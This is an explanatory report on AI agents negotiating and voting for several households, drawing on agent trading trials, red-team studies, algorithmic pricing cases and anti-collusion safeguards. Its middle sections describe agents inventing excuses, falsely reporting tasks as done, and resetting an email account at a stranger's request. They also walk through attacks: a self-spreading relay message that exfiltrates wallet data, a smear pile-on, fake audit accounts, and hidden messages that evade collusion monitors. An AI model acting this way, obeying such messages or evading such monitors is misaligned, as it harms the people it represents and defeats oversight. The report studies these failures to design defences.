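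The agents did follow instructions about style. Rowan, one of the employees, asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. It used that voice in every listing and bargained a seller down from $75 to $65 with a story about the holes in its boots. Nobody would mistake that story for a fact about Rowan. The agent had also announced in its request for a bike that it could spend up to $100. Tests of loyalty penalise this kind of leak, but it did little harm here because every agent had $100 and the sellers could have guessed the limit.

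### Invented details and a second snowboard

While two agents were arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, one of them excused a late reply with an invented house move, which was easier to believe. It added that it now had a "conversation-starting chair situation". Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. The visit went ahead, and nobody was worse off.

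If A's agent made the same invention in a cooperative and told the neighbours that A was moving out, D might stop looking for parking and wait for A's bay. D would have no reason to doubt the news, because agents do pass on true news about their households. The agent would have misrepresented A without trying to gain from it, so a check only for profitable lies would miss it.

Another agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. The agent had inferred his taste correctly but had no information about what he owned, and he had no chance to object before the deal closed.

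### Whether Project Deal could have revealed collusion

Anthropic designed Project Deal to test whether agents could trade for people and whether better models had an advantage. The company doesn't report looking for collusion, and the agents had little reason to collude. Few sellers offered the same thing, and each item could sell only once. The market lasted a week, which left little time to reward a partner or punish one that undercut. Agents for several buyers could have agreed not to bid against each other, but in the one such case the company describes, competing offers raised the price of a lab-grown ruby from $60 to $65.

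The employees made no joint decisions, so the agents had no vote or agenda to manipulate. The company also says it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. A cooperative whose agents will rent out the same few bays every month therefore can't rely on the trial for reassurance. Searching the records of all four markets, which contain 782 deals, could still show whether agents ever proposed a price floor or an exclusive arrangement.

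### Project Swap and what a 61% match means

In September 2026, Anthropic published the results of a more controlled trial. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books to one another, haggled and agreed on swaps.

Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents didn't know enough about the people they represented, as happened with the second snowboard.

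The agents' rankings of ten books matched their people's own on 61% of pairs, so the average agent ordered about 27 of the 45 pairs correctly and the other 18 incorrectly. Guessing would get about half the pairs right, so the chat took the agent about a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect match.

The 61% figure treats all of those errors equally, although some would not matter to the person affected. Someone who receives their second-favourite book instead of their favourite may not mind, but someone who receives their least favourite will.

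In a vote between two options, an agent that makes a mistake gives a full vote to the option its household doesn't prefer. Suppose agents vote for five households on whether to repair the roof or the lift, and each agent independently has a 61% chance of choosing the option its household prefers.

| How the five households would vote | Chance that their agents reach the same result |
|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 70% |
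| 4 to 1 | 62% |
| 3 to 2 | 54% |

When the households are closely divided, the agents' vote is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Even if each agent were right 90% of the time, the vote would give the wrong result more than a fifth of the time when households are split 3 to 2. A larger group wouldn't help if the agents' mistakes leaned the same way, as they did in Fell's trial on household energy.

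A bargaining agent needs to know how much its household values each option, which a ranking doesn't reveal. Suppose D would pay $40 for B's covered bay and $30 for A's uncovered one. An agent that swapped these values might rent A's bay for $38 and report that it had saved D $2, when D would be paying $8 more than the bay was worth to them.

Household agents may match their people on more or fewer than 61% of choices. Taste in books may be harder to guess than a preference about parking, and an agent that has handled a household's affairs for a year will know more than one that has talked to its members for five minutes. The figure is also an average, so some agents may know their people well while others do barely better than guessing. Still, it is a useful warning about newly set up agents, which may be the kind a cooperative tries first.

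Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions. An agent's model again made more difference to how well it negotiated than its instructions did. This is stronger evidence than the comparison in Project Deal, because the experimenters rather than the participants chose the instructions. But it comes from the same company and the same kind of people. The result also concerns how well an agent bargains, not how well it knows its person, and a stronger model can negotiate skilfully for a book that its person doesn't want.

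Agents that each have one book to swap can't fix prices, but they could shut someone out, for instance by trading only within a group and leaving everyone else with the unpopular books. Anthropic's summary covers how well the agents knew their people and how well they traded, but doesn't mention collusion. The re-runs would be a good place to look for it. If the same person ended up with a bad book in most of them, an auditor could read the messages to find out whether the book was unpopular or the other agents had agreed to avoid that person.

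### Agents that obeyed strangers

The people in Anthropic's trials wanted their agents to succeed. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a two-week trial in February 2026 in which 20 AI researchers used six agents and tried to break them.

The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to chat, email, files and a lasting memory. Four used the open model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner who set it up and controlled it, but other people could also message it.

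In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to keep a secret, a made-up password. The agent agreed, but later revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was. The researcher then asked it to delete the email that contained the password. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. It asked the researcher twice whether to go ahead, and she approved both times. It then reset the account and lost access to its mail, without properly checking that the secret was gone.

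The agent had recognised that the step was drastic and asked for permission twice, but it asked a stranger. Telling an agent to "ask before doing anything irreversible" works only if the agent asks its own principal. In a cooperative, the request might come from a neighbour the agent deals with every week. If D's agent accidentally revealed what D could pay and asked A's agent to erase the message, A's agent might destroy A's records to protect D.

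Shapira and colleagues report other cases in which agents obeyed people who didn't own them, gave away sensitive information or were fooled by someone posing as another person. In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. An agent might, for example, say it had deleted confidential information that was still accessible.

Unsafe practices also spread from agent to agent, and agents passed on damaging claims about others. If E's agent told the other agents that a roofer had cheated a customer, and they repeated it, the cooperative might reject the roofer before anyone checked the story.

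Some of the attacks failed. Shapira and colleagues describe some of these attempts, and they class four of their 16 cases as defensive. They borrowed their method from security testing, where the aim is to show that a weakness exists and one example is enough. They didn't try to estimate how often attacks succeed, so having eight harmful cases and four defensive ones doesn't mean that attacks succeed twice as often as they fail.

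The set-up also gave the agents more power than most households would. They could run any command on their own machines and rewrite their own instructions. The researchers let people the owner didn't trust write to an agent directly, which OpenClaw's makers advise against. A household could easily limit its agent's powers, since an agent that rents out parking doesn't need to be able to reset an email account. Avoiding messages from untrusted people is harder, because an agent that negotiates for a household has to read messages from outsiders, and some of them will want something the household doesn't.

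The researchers were looking for security failures and mostly found people manipulating agents. Unprompted collusion had little chance to appear because, although some agents shared a chat server and could have made agreements, they rarely started anything on their own. Even when their owners told them to act independently, they usually asked for detailed instructions. One agent, told to check its email and reply when appropriate, kept answering the same messages until somebody corrected it. Agents that act more independently would have more opportunities to collude, so the absence of collusion in this trial is weak evidence about whether they would.

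### Attacks on a network of more than 100 agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a larger test on an internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a human principal, and some had built up weeks of conversations and a reputation before the test. The agents ran on versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and used a public forum, private messages, a marketplace and a wallet. Microsoft doesn't say whether the wallets held real money or whether the personal details were genuine, so the harm to the principals may have been small.

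#### A message that spreads by itself

An attacker sent one agent a message that looked like a relay game. It told the agent to look up its principal's private wallet data, send it back and forward the instructions to another agent. All six agents in the test group did so. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached the platform's limits on how many actions they could take. It triggered more than 100 language model calls, which were billed to the victims' principals.

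This attack is hard to prevent with a simple rule because agents are supposed to share useful news with their neighbours. In the cooperative, someone posing as a contractor could send a fake notice asking every agent to confirm what its household can afford and "pass this on to the next flat".

#### A smear that other agents improved

The attacker next got a trusted agent to post a false claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously, and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 comments from the agent that posted it. Some agents invented evidence, such as a claim that the target had been probing for access permissions. One agent called the thread a "vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

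This comes closer to governance manipulation than anything in Anthropic's trials. Agents on the platform vote on one another's posts, and a low score restricts an agent's access to some tools. A smear could therefore limit what a person's agent can do for them, though Microsoft doesn't report whether the target lost any tools. The person whose agent made the accusation had neither written nor approved it.

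The agents who joined the pile-on seem to have treated the number of comments as evidence and then added their own. This wasn't collusion, because they had no agreement and gained nothing obvious from joining. The attacker had prompted some of the early support, so the test doesn't show that agents would start such a campaign unasked.

#### Three accounts with one owner

In another test, the attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names. Each contacted the victims separately about the same invented audit and suggested confirming it with the other two. Many of the victims complied. One received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with a list of five agents it had exchanged private messages with and summaries of the conversations. Another added text from the attacker to its own standing instructions.

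The false identities here made one party's claim look like three independent reports, whereas in the auctions and votes that theorists study, each extra account adds a bid or a ballot. A rule of one vote per flat would not stop this, because the attacker doesn't need to vote. A contractor's agent could persuade A's agent that the roof is unsafe by having two supposedly independent inspectors agree, and A's real vote would then be based on that claim.

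#### An agent that collects information for somebody else

The attacker also told one agent that it was another agent's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about that agent's set-up and report back. The recruited agent wrote its own, friendlier message rather than forwarding the attacker's, and expanded the request into a questionnaire. Within five messages, the target had revealed its principal's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact.

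The target never saw the attacker's name and would have found nothing strange in the recruited agent's request. B's agent could learn D's limit for the parking bay in the same way, by asking C's agent to help D's agent "get settled". C would then have helped B against D without knowing it, and an auditor who read only D's messages would blame C.

#### How far the results reach

Microsoft Research reports no overall success rate for these attacks. Six out of six agents forwarded the relay message, but it says only that "many" complied with the invented audit, so the share that complied is unclear. It also doesn't break the results down by model, so the older GPT-4o agents may account for much of the damage.

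In a related post, Microsoft compares the network with Magentic Marketplace. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to hidden commands in the marketplace, but even frontier models such as GPT-5 struggled in the network. This suggests that an agent can resist a dishonest shop and still trust another agent. However, the two tests used different attacks, and the network had no Claude agents, so the difference in results may have other causes.

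Microsoft found manipulation, although its own testers started every attack. It didn't test whether agents would collude to benefit the people they represent. The platform would suit such a test better than the others, because its agents were always on, could send private messages and traded with each other for weeks. Researchers could look for matching prices in the marketplace and then check the private messages for agreements.

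### Agents that resisted

Some of Microsoft's agents refused to take part in the invented audit. One, faced with three accounts that vouched for each other, correctly answered that "a chorus is not a credential". Microsoft doesn't explain why these agents refused when others with similar tools complied.

A few agents became more cautious over time. One began posting regular warnings about suspicious content, although it had only a general instruction to protect its principal's private data. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the forum's most popular posts. Other agents later used the manifesto's wording when they refused attacks that had worked before, and newcomers adopted the same norms before anyone had attacked them.

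Microsoft Research treats this as an early sign that a network can develop its own defences. That is plausible, but nobody ran the same network without the manifesto for comparison. The agents also kept a memory of earlier conversations, so some may have recognised an attack they had already seen.

The warnings seem to have spread much as the smear did, through a popular post that other agents repeated. A cooperative whose agents learn caution from one another would therefore be exposed to bad advice too. If E's agent posted a "safety guide" that told agents to distrust quotes from every roofer but one, the others might follow it for the same reason they followed the manifesto.

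## Observations of software and agents already acting for many parties

Researchers arranged all the trials with real people's agents, and none lasted more than a few weeks. Some related systems have run for longer without researchers in charge. Software sets rents and petrol prices for competing sellers, online organisations vote by token, and a public network for AI agents opened in January 2026. Each resembles the cooperative in one respect but lacks another of its important features.

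### One supplier for many landlords

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. It is one supplier serving parties who are supposed to compete, like the building manager who lends every household an agent.

In August 2024 the US government and eight states sued RealPage. According to the Justice Department, competing landlords agreed to give the company private information about their rents and lease terms. RealPage used the pooled data to train and run its software, which recommended rents to each landlord based partly on its rivals' data. An "auto accept" function let landlords adopt the recommendations automatically, and RealPage's pricing advisers monitored whether landlords complied. The software also tended to maximize price increases and minimize price cuts.

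Suppose two buildings on one street each have an empty flat at $1,500 a month. Neither landlord knows about the other's empty flat, and each is considering cutting the rent to $1,450. If the second landlord rents out their flat, software with access to both landlords' records can recommend that the first keep the rent at $1,500. The next renter then pays $50 a month more than if the first landlord had cut the rent, even though the two landlords have never spoken.

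*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) describes this kind of arrangement as hub-and-spoke collusion, with the software as the hub. Competitors don't need to exchange messages or watch each other's prices. A search of the agents' messages in the cooperative would miss this collusion, because the coordination would happen on the supplier's computers. RealPage's case may have involved direct communication as well, since the government also alleged that the company hosted meetings where competing property managers shared sensitive information.

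The renters were outsiders to the contracts between RealPage and the landlords. It is harder to tell how easily they could have rented an apartment that wasn't priced with RealPage. The government put RealPage's market share at about 80%, but that is its share of sales of this kind of software, not of apartments. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in three of the state's metropolitan areas (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*).

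The government also accused RealPage of protecting a monopoly, arguing that more landlords meant more data, which made it harder for other software companies to compete. Households could likewise have a reason to choose the supplier their neighbours use, because an agent would bargain better if its supplier already knew what the neighbours would accept.

#### Where the case stands

The lawsuits against RealPage have reached different stages. In May 2026, a federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, which did not require the company to admit wrongdoing, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. The states' suit continues, and a court refused to dismiss it around the start of October, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage*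 (2026). The District of Columbia's separate suit was due for trial in March 2027 until the judge cancelled the date, as Monterose (2026) reported in *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

Renters began suing RealPage and landlords over rent pricing in late 2022. The defendants included about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, according to Strupp (2026) in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. On 15 October 2026 a court approved settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and managers, who deny wrongdoing. The renters' claims against RealPage continue, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025*.

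The fund will be divided using estimates that renters overpaid by 2% to 13%, depending on the local market. On a rent of $1,500, that is $30 to $195 a month. The court has not ruled on the allegations, so these figures are not court findings. Higher rents alone would not prove collusion either, because software can also raise a landlord's income by forecasting demand better.

#### What the settlement would mean in a small building

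Under the federal settlement, RealPage may no longer use competitors' private data when it calculates rents. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage also had to remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned the prices of competing users. A court-appointed monitor checks that it complies.

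These terms suit a market of thousands of flats, where last year's leases reveal little about what a particular landlord will accept today. They would protect five households less well, because if B accepted $25 for the bay last year, B will probably accept a similar amount this year, and a supplier that remembers the figure can still use it. The terms also do not restrict the use of public prices, and agents in the laboratory markets needed only public prices to keep prices high.

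Unlike a household's agent, RealPage recommends prices rather than bargaining. Its customers are businesses, and the renters have no software negotiating for them. The case is good evidence that a shared supplier creates an opportunity for collusion and that regulators take it seriously, but weaker evidence about how much such a supplier raises prices.

### Petrol stations with pricing programs

German petrol stations are closer to the laboratory markets, with a few sellers in each area whose pricing programs learn from experience and react to one another. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how the stations' margins (the gap between pump price and wholesale price) changed after such programs became widely available in 2017.

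Germany collects petrol prices from every station, so the economists could follow each one closely. However, they had no list of which stations used the software and had to infer it. As Clark and Ershov, two of the four economists, explain in their summary, the team looked for sudden changes in four habits:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how fast it reacted to a competitor's change
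- how strongly it reacted to changes in the price of crude oil
- how strongly it reacted to local weather

For each habit, the study identified the week in which a station's behaviour changed most clearly. It counted the station as an adopter if at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software.

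A well-run station might both buy the software and earn more for other reasons, so comparing adopters with other stations would not isolate the software's effect. The economists therefore used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted as an instrumental variable. They reasoned that a brand's headquarters can make adoption cheaper for all its stations, and that a decision at headquarters should have little to do with whether one station has a good manager. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

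#### Why the economists suspect collusion

Margins did not rise at stations that adopted the software but had no local competitor, as they should have if it simply forecast demand better. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only where every station had adopted the software, by almost 40% compared with areas where none had.

Brands that bought software in 2017 did not earn more at their stations without competitors, which suggests that they had not also decided at the same time to charge more everywhere.

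The stations' reactions to each other's prices also fit the theory of collusion. Where all stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to cut its price immediately after a competitor did, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Sellers in competitive markets also match prices quickly, so this pattern would be weak evidence of collusion without the higher margins.

The first draft of the study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020), found that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in an area had adopted pricing software. The economists argue that programs unable to compete well would have raised margins straight away, whereas programs learning to avoid undercutting would need time.

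#### How firm the numbers are

The draft and the later version used different rules to identify adopters, and the results changed with them.

| | 2020 draft | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Habits examined | 3 | 4 |
| Longest gap between two changes | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Stations counted as adopters | about 30% | about 20% |
| Rise in margins after adoption | 9% | about 15% |
| Rise in small markets where all adopted | 28% (two stations) | almost 40% (two or three stations) |

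The 28% in the draft came to 2.2 cents a litre, or about €1.10 on a 50-litre tank. When the economists used local broadband quality as their instrument instead of the brand's decisions, the draft's estimates were about five times as large. In every version, margins rose where competitors adopted together, but the size of the rise depends a good deal on the method.

The test for adoption could also mislabel stations in a way that affects the main result. A station without the software might start changing its price more often because the station across the road did, and the test could then count both as adopters. The draft notes in response that in many two-station areas only one station qualified. That makes widespread mislabelling less likely but doesn't rule it out in particular areas.

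Nobody outside the trade knows which software each station used, and this is a larger gap. If two neighbouring stations had different programs, the study is evidence that independent programs can learn to keep prices up, but if both had the same supplier, the result may be more like RealPage. The draft names a Danish supplier, a2i Systems, that advertised to several brands. The economists also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any company they mention.

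These programs don't exchange messages or represent neighbours, and they learned from sales data rather than text. A language model has already been trained on text about how markets work, so it may reach the same prices in less than a year.

A cooperative that tries agents cautiously could still miss this pattern. If A gets an agent first and B keeps setting the rent by hand, the parking market may look as competitive as before. Competition would weaken after B gets an agent too, but a six-month trial might end before anybody noticed.

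### Organisations that vote by token

For group decisions, the nearest working examples are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which manage shared money through software on a blockchain. Unlike sellers of flats and petrol, DAO members vote, using tokens that they can buy and sell. Each token usually carries one vote.

Giving each token one vote makes false identities pointless, because 100 tokens carry 100 votes whether they sit in one account or fifty. But it also lets people buy influence, and low turnout reduces the cost. If the holders of 8% of the tokens vote, a bloc with just over 4% of all tokens decides the result.

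Holders of tokens in Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange, vote on which of its trading pools receive rewards, and other projects pay holders to vote for particular pools. Everyone can see the offers, so this is closer to lobbying with money than to a secret trade, but a holder who doesn't care about the outcome still has a reason to vote for whoever pays most.

The attack on Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, in April 2022 went further, because the attacker only borrowed the votes. Beanstalk had an emergency procedure that could carry out a proposal after one day if two-thirds of the voting power supported it. The attacker submitted a proposal to send themselves the project's funds. A day later, they took out about $1 billion in flash loans, which need no collateral because the borrower repays them within the same transaction. In that one transaction, the attacker exchanged the money for voting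 power, approved the proposal, collected the funds and repaid the loans. The project lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept roughly $80 million.

Beanstalk's software followed its rules exactly. The proposal had been public for a day, but the vote was over in seconds, so the members had no chance to respond to it. The rules also counted the voting power an account had when it voted, rather than what it had held before the proposal appeared.

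A cooperative with one vote per flat can't lose its repair fund in this way unless it lets agents transfer votes. Suppose A's and C's agents may lend their votes when their households have no strong opinion. E's agent could borrow both for an afternoon, perhaps in return for a favour, and carry a proposal by three votes to two. Each lending household might think its own loan was harmless.

Many DAOs let members hand their votes to a delegate, which helps with low turnout but concentrates power in the delegates who attract the most tokens. A human delegate also casts everyone's votes the same way, even if the members disagree. Separate AI delegates could follow each member's wishes and take part in every vote, which would make control more expensive to buy. But if most of them ran on one model, a proposal worded to appeal to that model could win all of those agents' votes.

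### Moltbook and the people behind its agents

Moltbook is a discussion site, modelled on Reddit, whose users are supposed to be AI agents. Most run on OpenClaw, the software that Shapira and colleagues used in their trial. People set up the agents, which post, comment and vote on each other's posts in public. Within days of the site's launch, the agents appeared to have founded a religion, written manifestos against humanity and begun to invent a secret language.

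Moltbook had far fewer independent participants than accounts. The security company Wiz got into the site's unprotected database and reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register agents in bulk, and people could post while posing as agents. Fortune (2026) quoted Wiz's Gal Nagli as saying that the site had no way to distinguish an AI from "just a human with a script".

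That average covers all registered accounts, including many that never did anything. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected the site's posts and comments from January to October and found that about 185,000 agents, 12% of those registered, had ever taken part. Nobody has published how many people were behind those active agents.

#### Telling agents from people by their timing

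Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to work out which posts people had prompted. An OpenClaw agent normally wakes at fixed intervals of four hours or more, checks the site and decides whether to post, but a person can make it post at any time. Li therefore measured how irregular each account's posting was by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap.

For example, an account with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2. One with gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours has the same average gap but scores about 1.4. Li classed accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and took scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15% were autonomous by this measure, 55% showed signs of human influence and the rest fell in between.

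Li also traced six of the episodes that made the site famous, and none began with a clearly autonomous account. The religion and the talk of consciousness both started with accounts that posted irregularly. The agents' habit of writing about "my human" came from suggestions in the site's instructions.

These figures are rough, since a script that posts spam every ten minutes would count as autonomous and an agent that posts whenever its owner's calendar changes would count as human-influenced. Li checked the method against a 44-hour shutdown, after which every account had to log in again. Irregular accounts made up 88% of those that posted in the first six hours, which Li takes as evidence that people came back first. But Li also reports a high share of regular accounts over the following days, and explains that they needed no new set-up and resumed before people did. These two explanations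 conflict, so the shutdown supports the method less than Li suggests.

An agent that posts on a schedule may still be following its owner's instructions closely. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent told to promote a currency will promote it every four hours without further prompting.

#### Four accounts and a third of the comments

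The clearest case of coordination on the site probably wasn't the agents' own work. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about 32% of those Li analysed, nearly all on 5 February. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds.

Li concludes at one point that a single person controlled all four agents. The timing supports this, but the wording of the comments was more varied than that of ordinary accounts, which could mean several operators or one who varied the instructions on purpose. In either case, someone who saw only the comments might have thought that four popular agents had independently taken an interest in the same posts.

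An investigator who finds three agents backing the same roofer would therefore need to know who controls them before concluding that the agents colluded.

*When Agents Talk* also found that people got around Moltbook's checks to run spam campaigns and post text with hidden commands for other agents. Microsoft's testers had used similar methods on a private network, but the attackers on Moltbook were members of the public with their own aims.

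#### Why Moltbook reveals little about collusion

Collusion usually depends on dealing with the same partners repeatedly, which Moltbook's agents rarely did. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated only about 1% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% in human social networks. About 94% of comments were replies to a post rather than to another comment.

The agents also had little to gain from an agreement, because their votes affected the ranking of posts and not a shared budget or a scarce parking bay. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case from July 2026 in which agents that OpenAI was testing did coordinate, using a hidden message board while they attacked the company Hugging Face. Those agents all belonged to one operator and did not act for separate principals.

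Most of Moltbook's owners seem to have lost interest quickly. De Marzo and colleagues found that weekly active agents peaked at about 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90%. Of the 629 accounts that Li first classed as autonomous, three-quarters posted nothing in the later part of the study. An abandoned agent on a discussion site goes quiet, but a household's agent that still has permission to rent, spend and vote could keep doing all three after the household has stopped reading the messages.

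## Trials of rules and safeguards

A household that has stopped reading its agent's messages needs safeguards that work without its attention. Researchers have tested some on language models, mainly penalties, contracts and mediators. Others, such as notifying neighbours of a deal, are supported only by reasoning.

### Penalties compared with a written ban

The simplest safeguard is to forbid collusion in every agent's instructions. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban to penalties that a program enforced. It used Lin and colleagues' market, in which two firms that can't exchange messages choose how much of each of two goods to make. The experiment counted the firms as colluding if they divided the market, each leaving one good to the other more than competition would explain.

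In the first condition, the agents had no rules. In the second, their instructions contained a fixed text against collusion and market division. In the third, a program checked the public results every round for warning signs, such as one firm dominating a product, and could issue a warning, then a fine, then a suspension. Fines rose from 35% of a round's profit to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A firm that changed its behaviour could earn credits that reduced its penalty. Each condition had 90 runs, with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash used alone and in pairs.

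| Result | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe market division | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Runs with strong or severe market division | 71% | 69% | 24% |

The small improvement under the written ban could easily be due to chance. With GPT-5 Mini in both firms, market division was worse under the ban, though each condition had only 15 such runs. Keppo and colleagues found that the same model did respond to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. Their agents set prices rather than quantities, which may explain the difference. It is easy to recognize that a high price might break the rule, but dropping a less profitable product may not look like dividing a market.

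A penalty should deter collusion if its cost, multiplied by the chance of incurring it, is at least as large as the gain. A and B each gain $6 a week by holding the parking price at the agreed level. If a check catches them one week in four, the penalty has to cost each of them at least $24.

Publishing the penalties wasn't enough to deter the agents from the start. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. Total profit was 16% lower than with no rules, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute to weaker collusion and the fines. The agents also received a notice every round with their status and advice on how to recover, so some of the improvement may have come from the notices rather than the fines.

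A larger problem is that the program penalised much the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion. An agent could have learned to make just enough of the second good to avoid a fine while still keeping prices high. A program that looks for market division might also wrongly fine B for renting out a bay only at weekends, when B does so because B drives to work during the week.

A community could also reward agents for reporting collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists leniency programmes among the tools that authorities use against human cartels. These programmes reduce or cancel the penalty for a member who reports the cartel. If the cooperative had one, B's agent could save B a fine by reporting the agreement with A before A's agent did. The agent could therefore have a reason to report it even if it served only B's interests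 and not the renters'.

### Contracts, mediators and reputation

Penalties discourage agents from colluding against others. Other rules help agents cooperate when each would gain by betraying the others. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several such rules in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. They told six models to maximise their own points and tested every combination.

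The table shows how much of the possible gain from full cooperation the agents achieved on average.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| No added rule | 7% |
| New partners, with a record of each partner's partners | 23% |
| New partners, with a record of each partner's own choices | 32% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator | 70% |
| A contract | 80% |

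The contracts bound the agents to pay one another depending on what each agent did. A mediator was a published plan that determined the actions of every agent that delegated its decision to it. In both cases, each agent proposed a version, the agents voted for every proposal they found acceptable, and the proposal with the most votes took effect.

A mediator bases its choice on which agents have joined. Suppose one offers to set the parking price for A and B. If both agents join, it sets the high price, and each household earns $10 a week. If only B joins, it sets B's price low, so A can earn at most $4 instead of the $16 it would get by undercutting B's high price. Both agents do best by joining, even if the market lasts only one week.

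The mediator in this example solves a problem for A and B by creating a cartel at the expense of C, D and E. The games in *CoopEval* have no outsiders, so an arrangement that scored 80% there might be just as good at sustaining a price agreement. A community that offers its agents contracts or mediators therefore has to decide who votes on the terms, and in this case the renters would need a vote.

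Contracts also divided the gains unequally. On a scale where 0 is the result when nobody cooperates and 1 is the result when everyone does, Gemini 3 Flash without step-by-step reasoning averaged 1.14, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o averaged 0.45. An agent could score above 1 by receiving payments from others. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games. A household with a generous agent could therefore sign a contract that helps the group and still lose money to its neighbours.

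The weak results for reputation are a reason to be careful about copying human institutions. The agents cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Giving them more information about a partner's past dealings didn't help. If the cooperative published a rating for each household's agent, the other agents might not reward those that had cooperated.

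Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users repeatedly switching to the models that scored best. Cooperation rose to between 90% and 100% with repeated play, mediators and contracts, but fell without them. This is encouraging for communities whose members can change agents, although the simulation again counts only the players' gains.

### Reading the agents' messages

The cooperative could require agents to keep an open log of their messages and have another program review it. This should catch a plainly worded price agreement. But *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) explains that a reviewer that sees only the conversation can, in principle, always miss collusion, because agents can hide messages in ordinary text. Nakamura and colleagues therefore argue that an auditor also needs to examine what the agents do.

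Some newer detectors, called probes, look for signs of collusion in a model's internal activity. Their reported accuracy is high, but they are easy to test badly. If only the colluding agents are told to collude, a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* therefore adds agents that were told to collude and refused. It also gives agents identical prompts and lets them choose whether to collude. The probes could still identify the colluders, even from messages written before the colluders said anything suspicious.

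That is better evidence that probes can detect a decision to collude. But a household usually can't access a commercial model's internals, so the supplier would have to run the probe. If the supplier profits from the collusion, as a building manager might, it has little reason to run it.

Reviewing messages also reduces privacy. B's agent might learn from the full log of D's negotiation with B that D would pay $40. The cooperative could give the log only to the reviewer, but it would then have to trust the reviewer with every household's limits. Reviewing messages also wouldn't stop sellers from matching prices by watching a public board, as Anthropic's sellers did.

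### One account for each household

Identity checks would stop A from using a second account, in the name of an invented lodger, to avoid the Clarke tax. The cooperative could give each flat one digital key and accept only one signed report per key.

The key doesn't show whether A has lent it to E for an afternoon. Replacing a lost key creates another chance for abuse, since somebody has to check that the person asking for a new one lives there.

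Checking the identities of agents from outside the building is harder. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the missing infrastructure that other safeguards depend on. To catch a contractor that submits three "competing" quotes, the cooperative would need to know which business controls each agent, not just that each has a valid key. No experiment covered here measures how much such checks reduce manipulation, so the case for them rests on theory and on attacks that succeeded without them.

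### Agents from different suppliers

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that mixing different models did little to prevent collusion. On their scale from 0 to 4, market division averaged 3.2 between different models and 3.0 between copies of the same model. With penalties in place, both averages were 1.8.

Judging by the pricing experiments, the cooperative may keep rents lower by hiding each owner's prices from the others than by asking owners to choose different brands of AI agent.

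Variety is still useful in other ways, because agents from several suppliers are less likely to make the same mistake about a roofer or fall for the same misleading message. But some households would end up with weaker agents, and in Anthropic's office market the people with weaker agents got worse prices. Using a single model for everyone avoids that inequality but gives one supplier influence over the whole building.

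### Approval by the household and notice to neighbours

Requiring a person to approve each deal protects a household against its own agent's mistakes. It would have given Anthropic's snowboard buyer a chance to reject a second, identical board. A code guard like Liu's can enforce the requirement.

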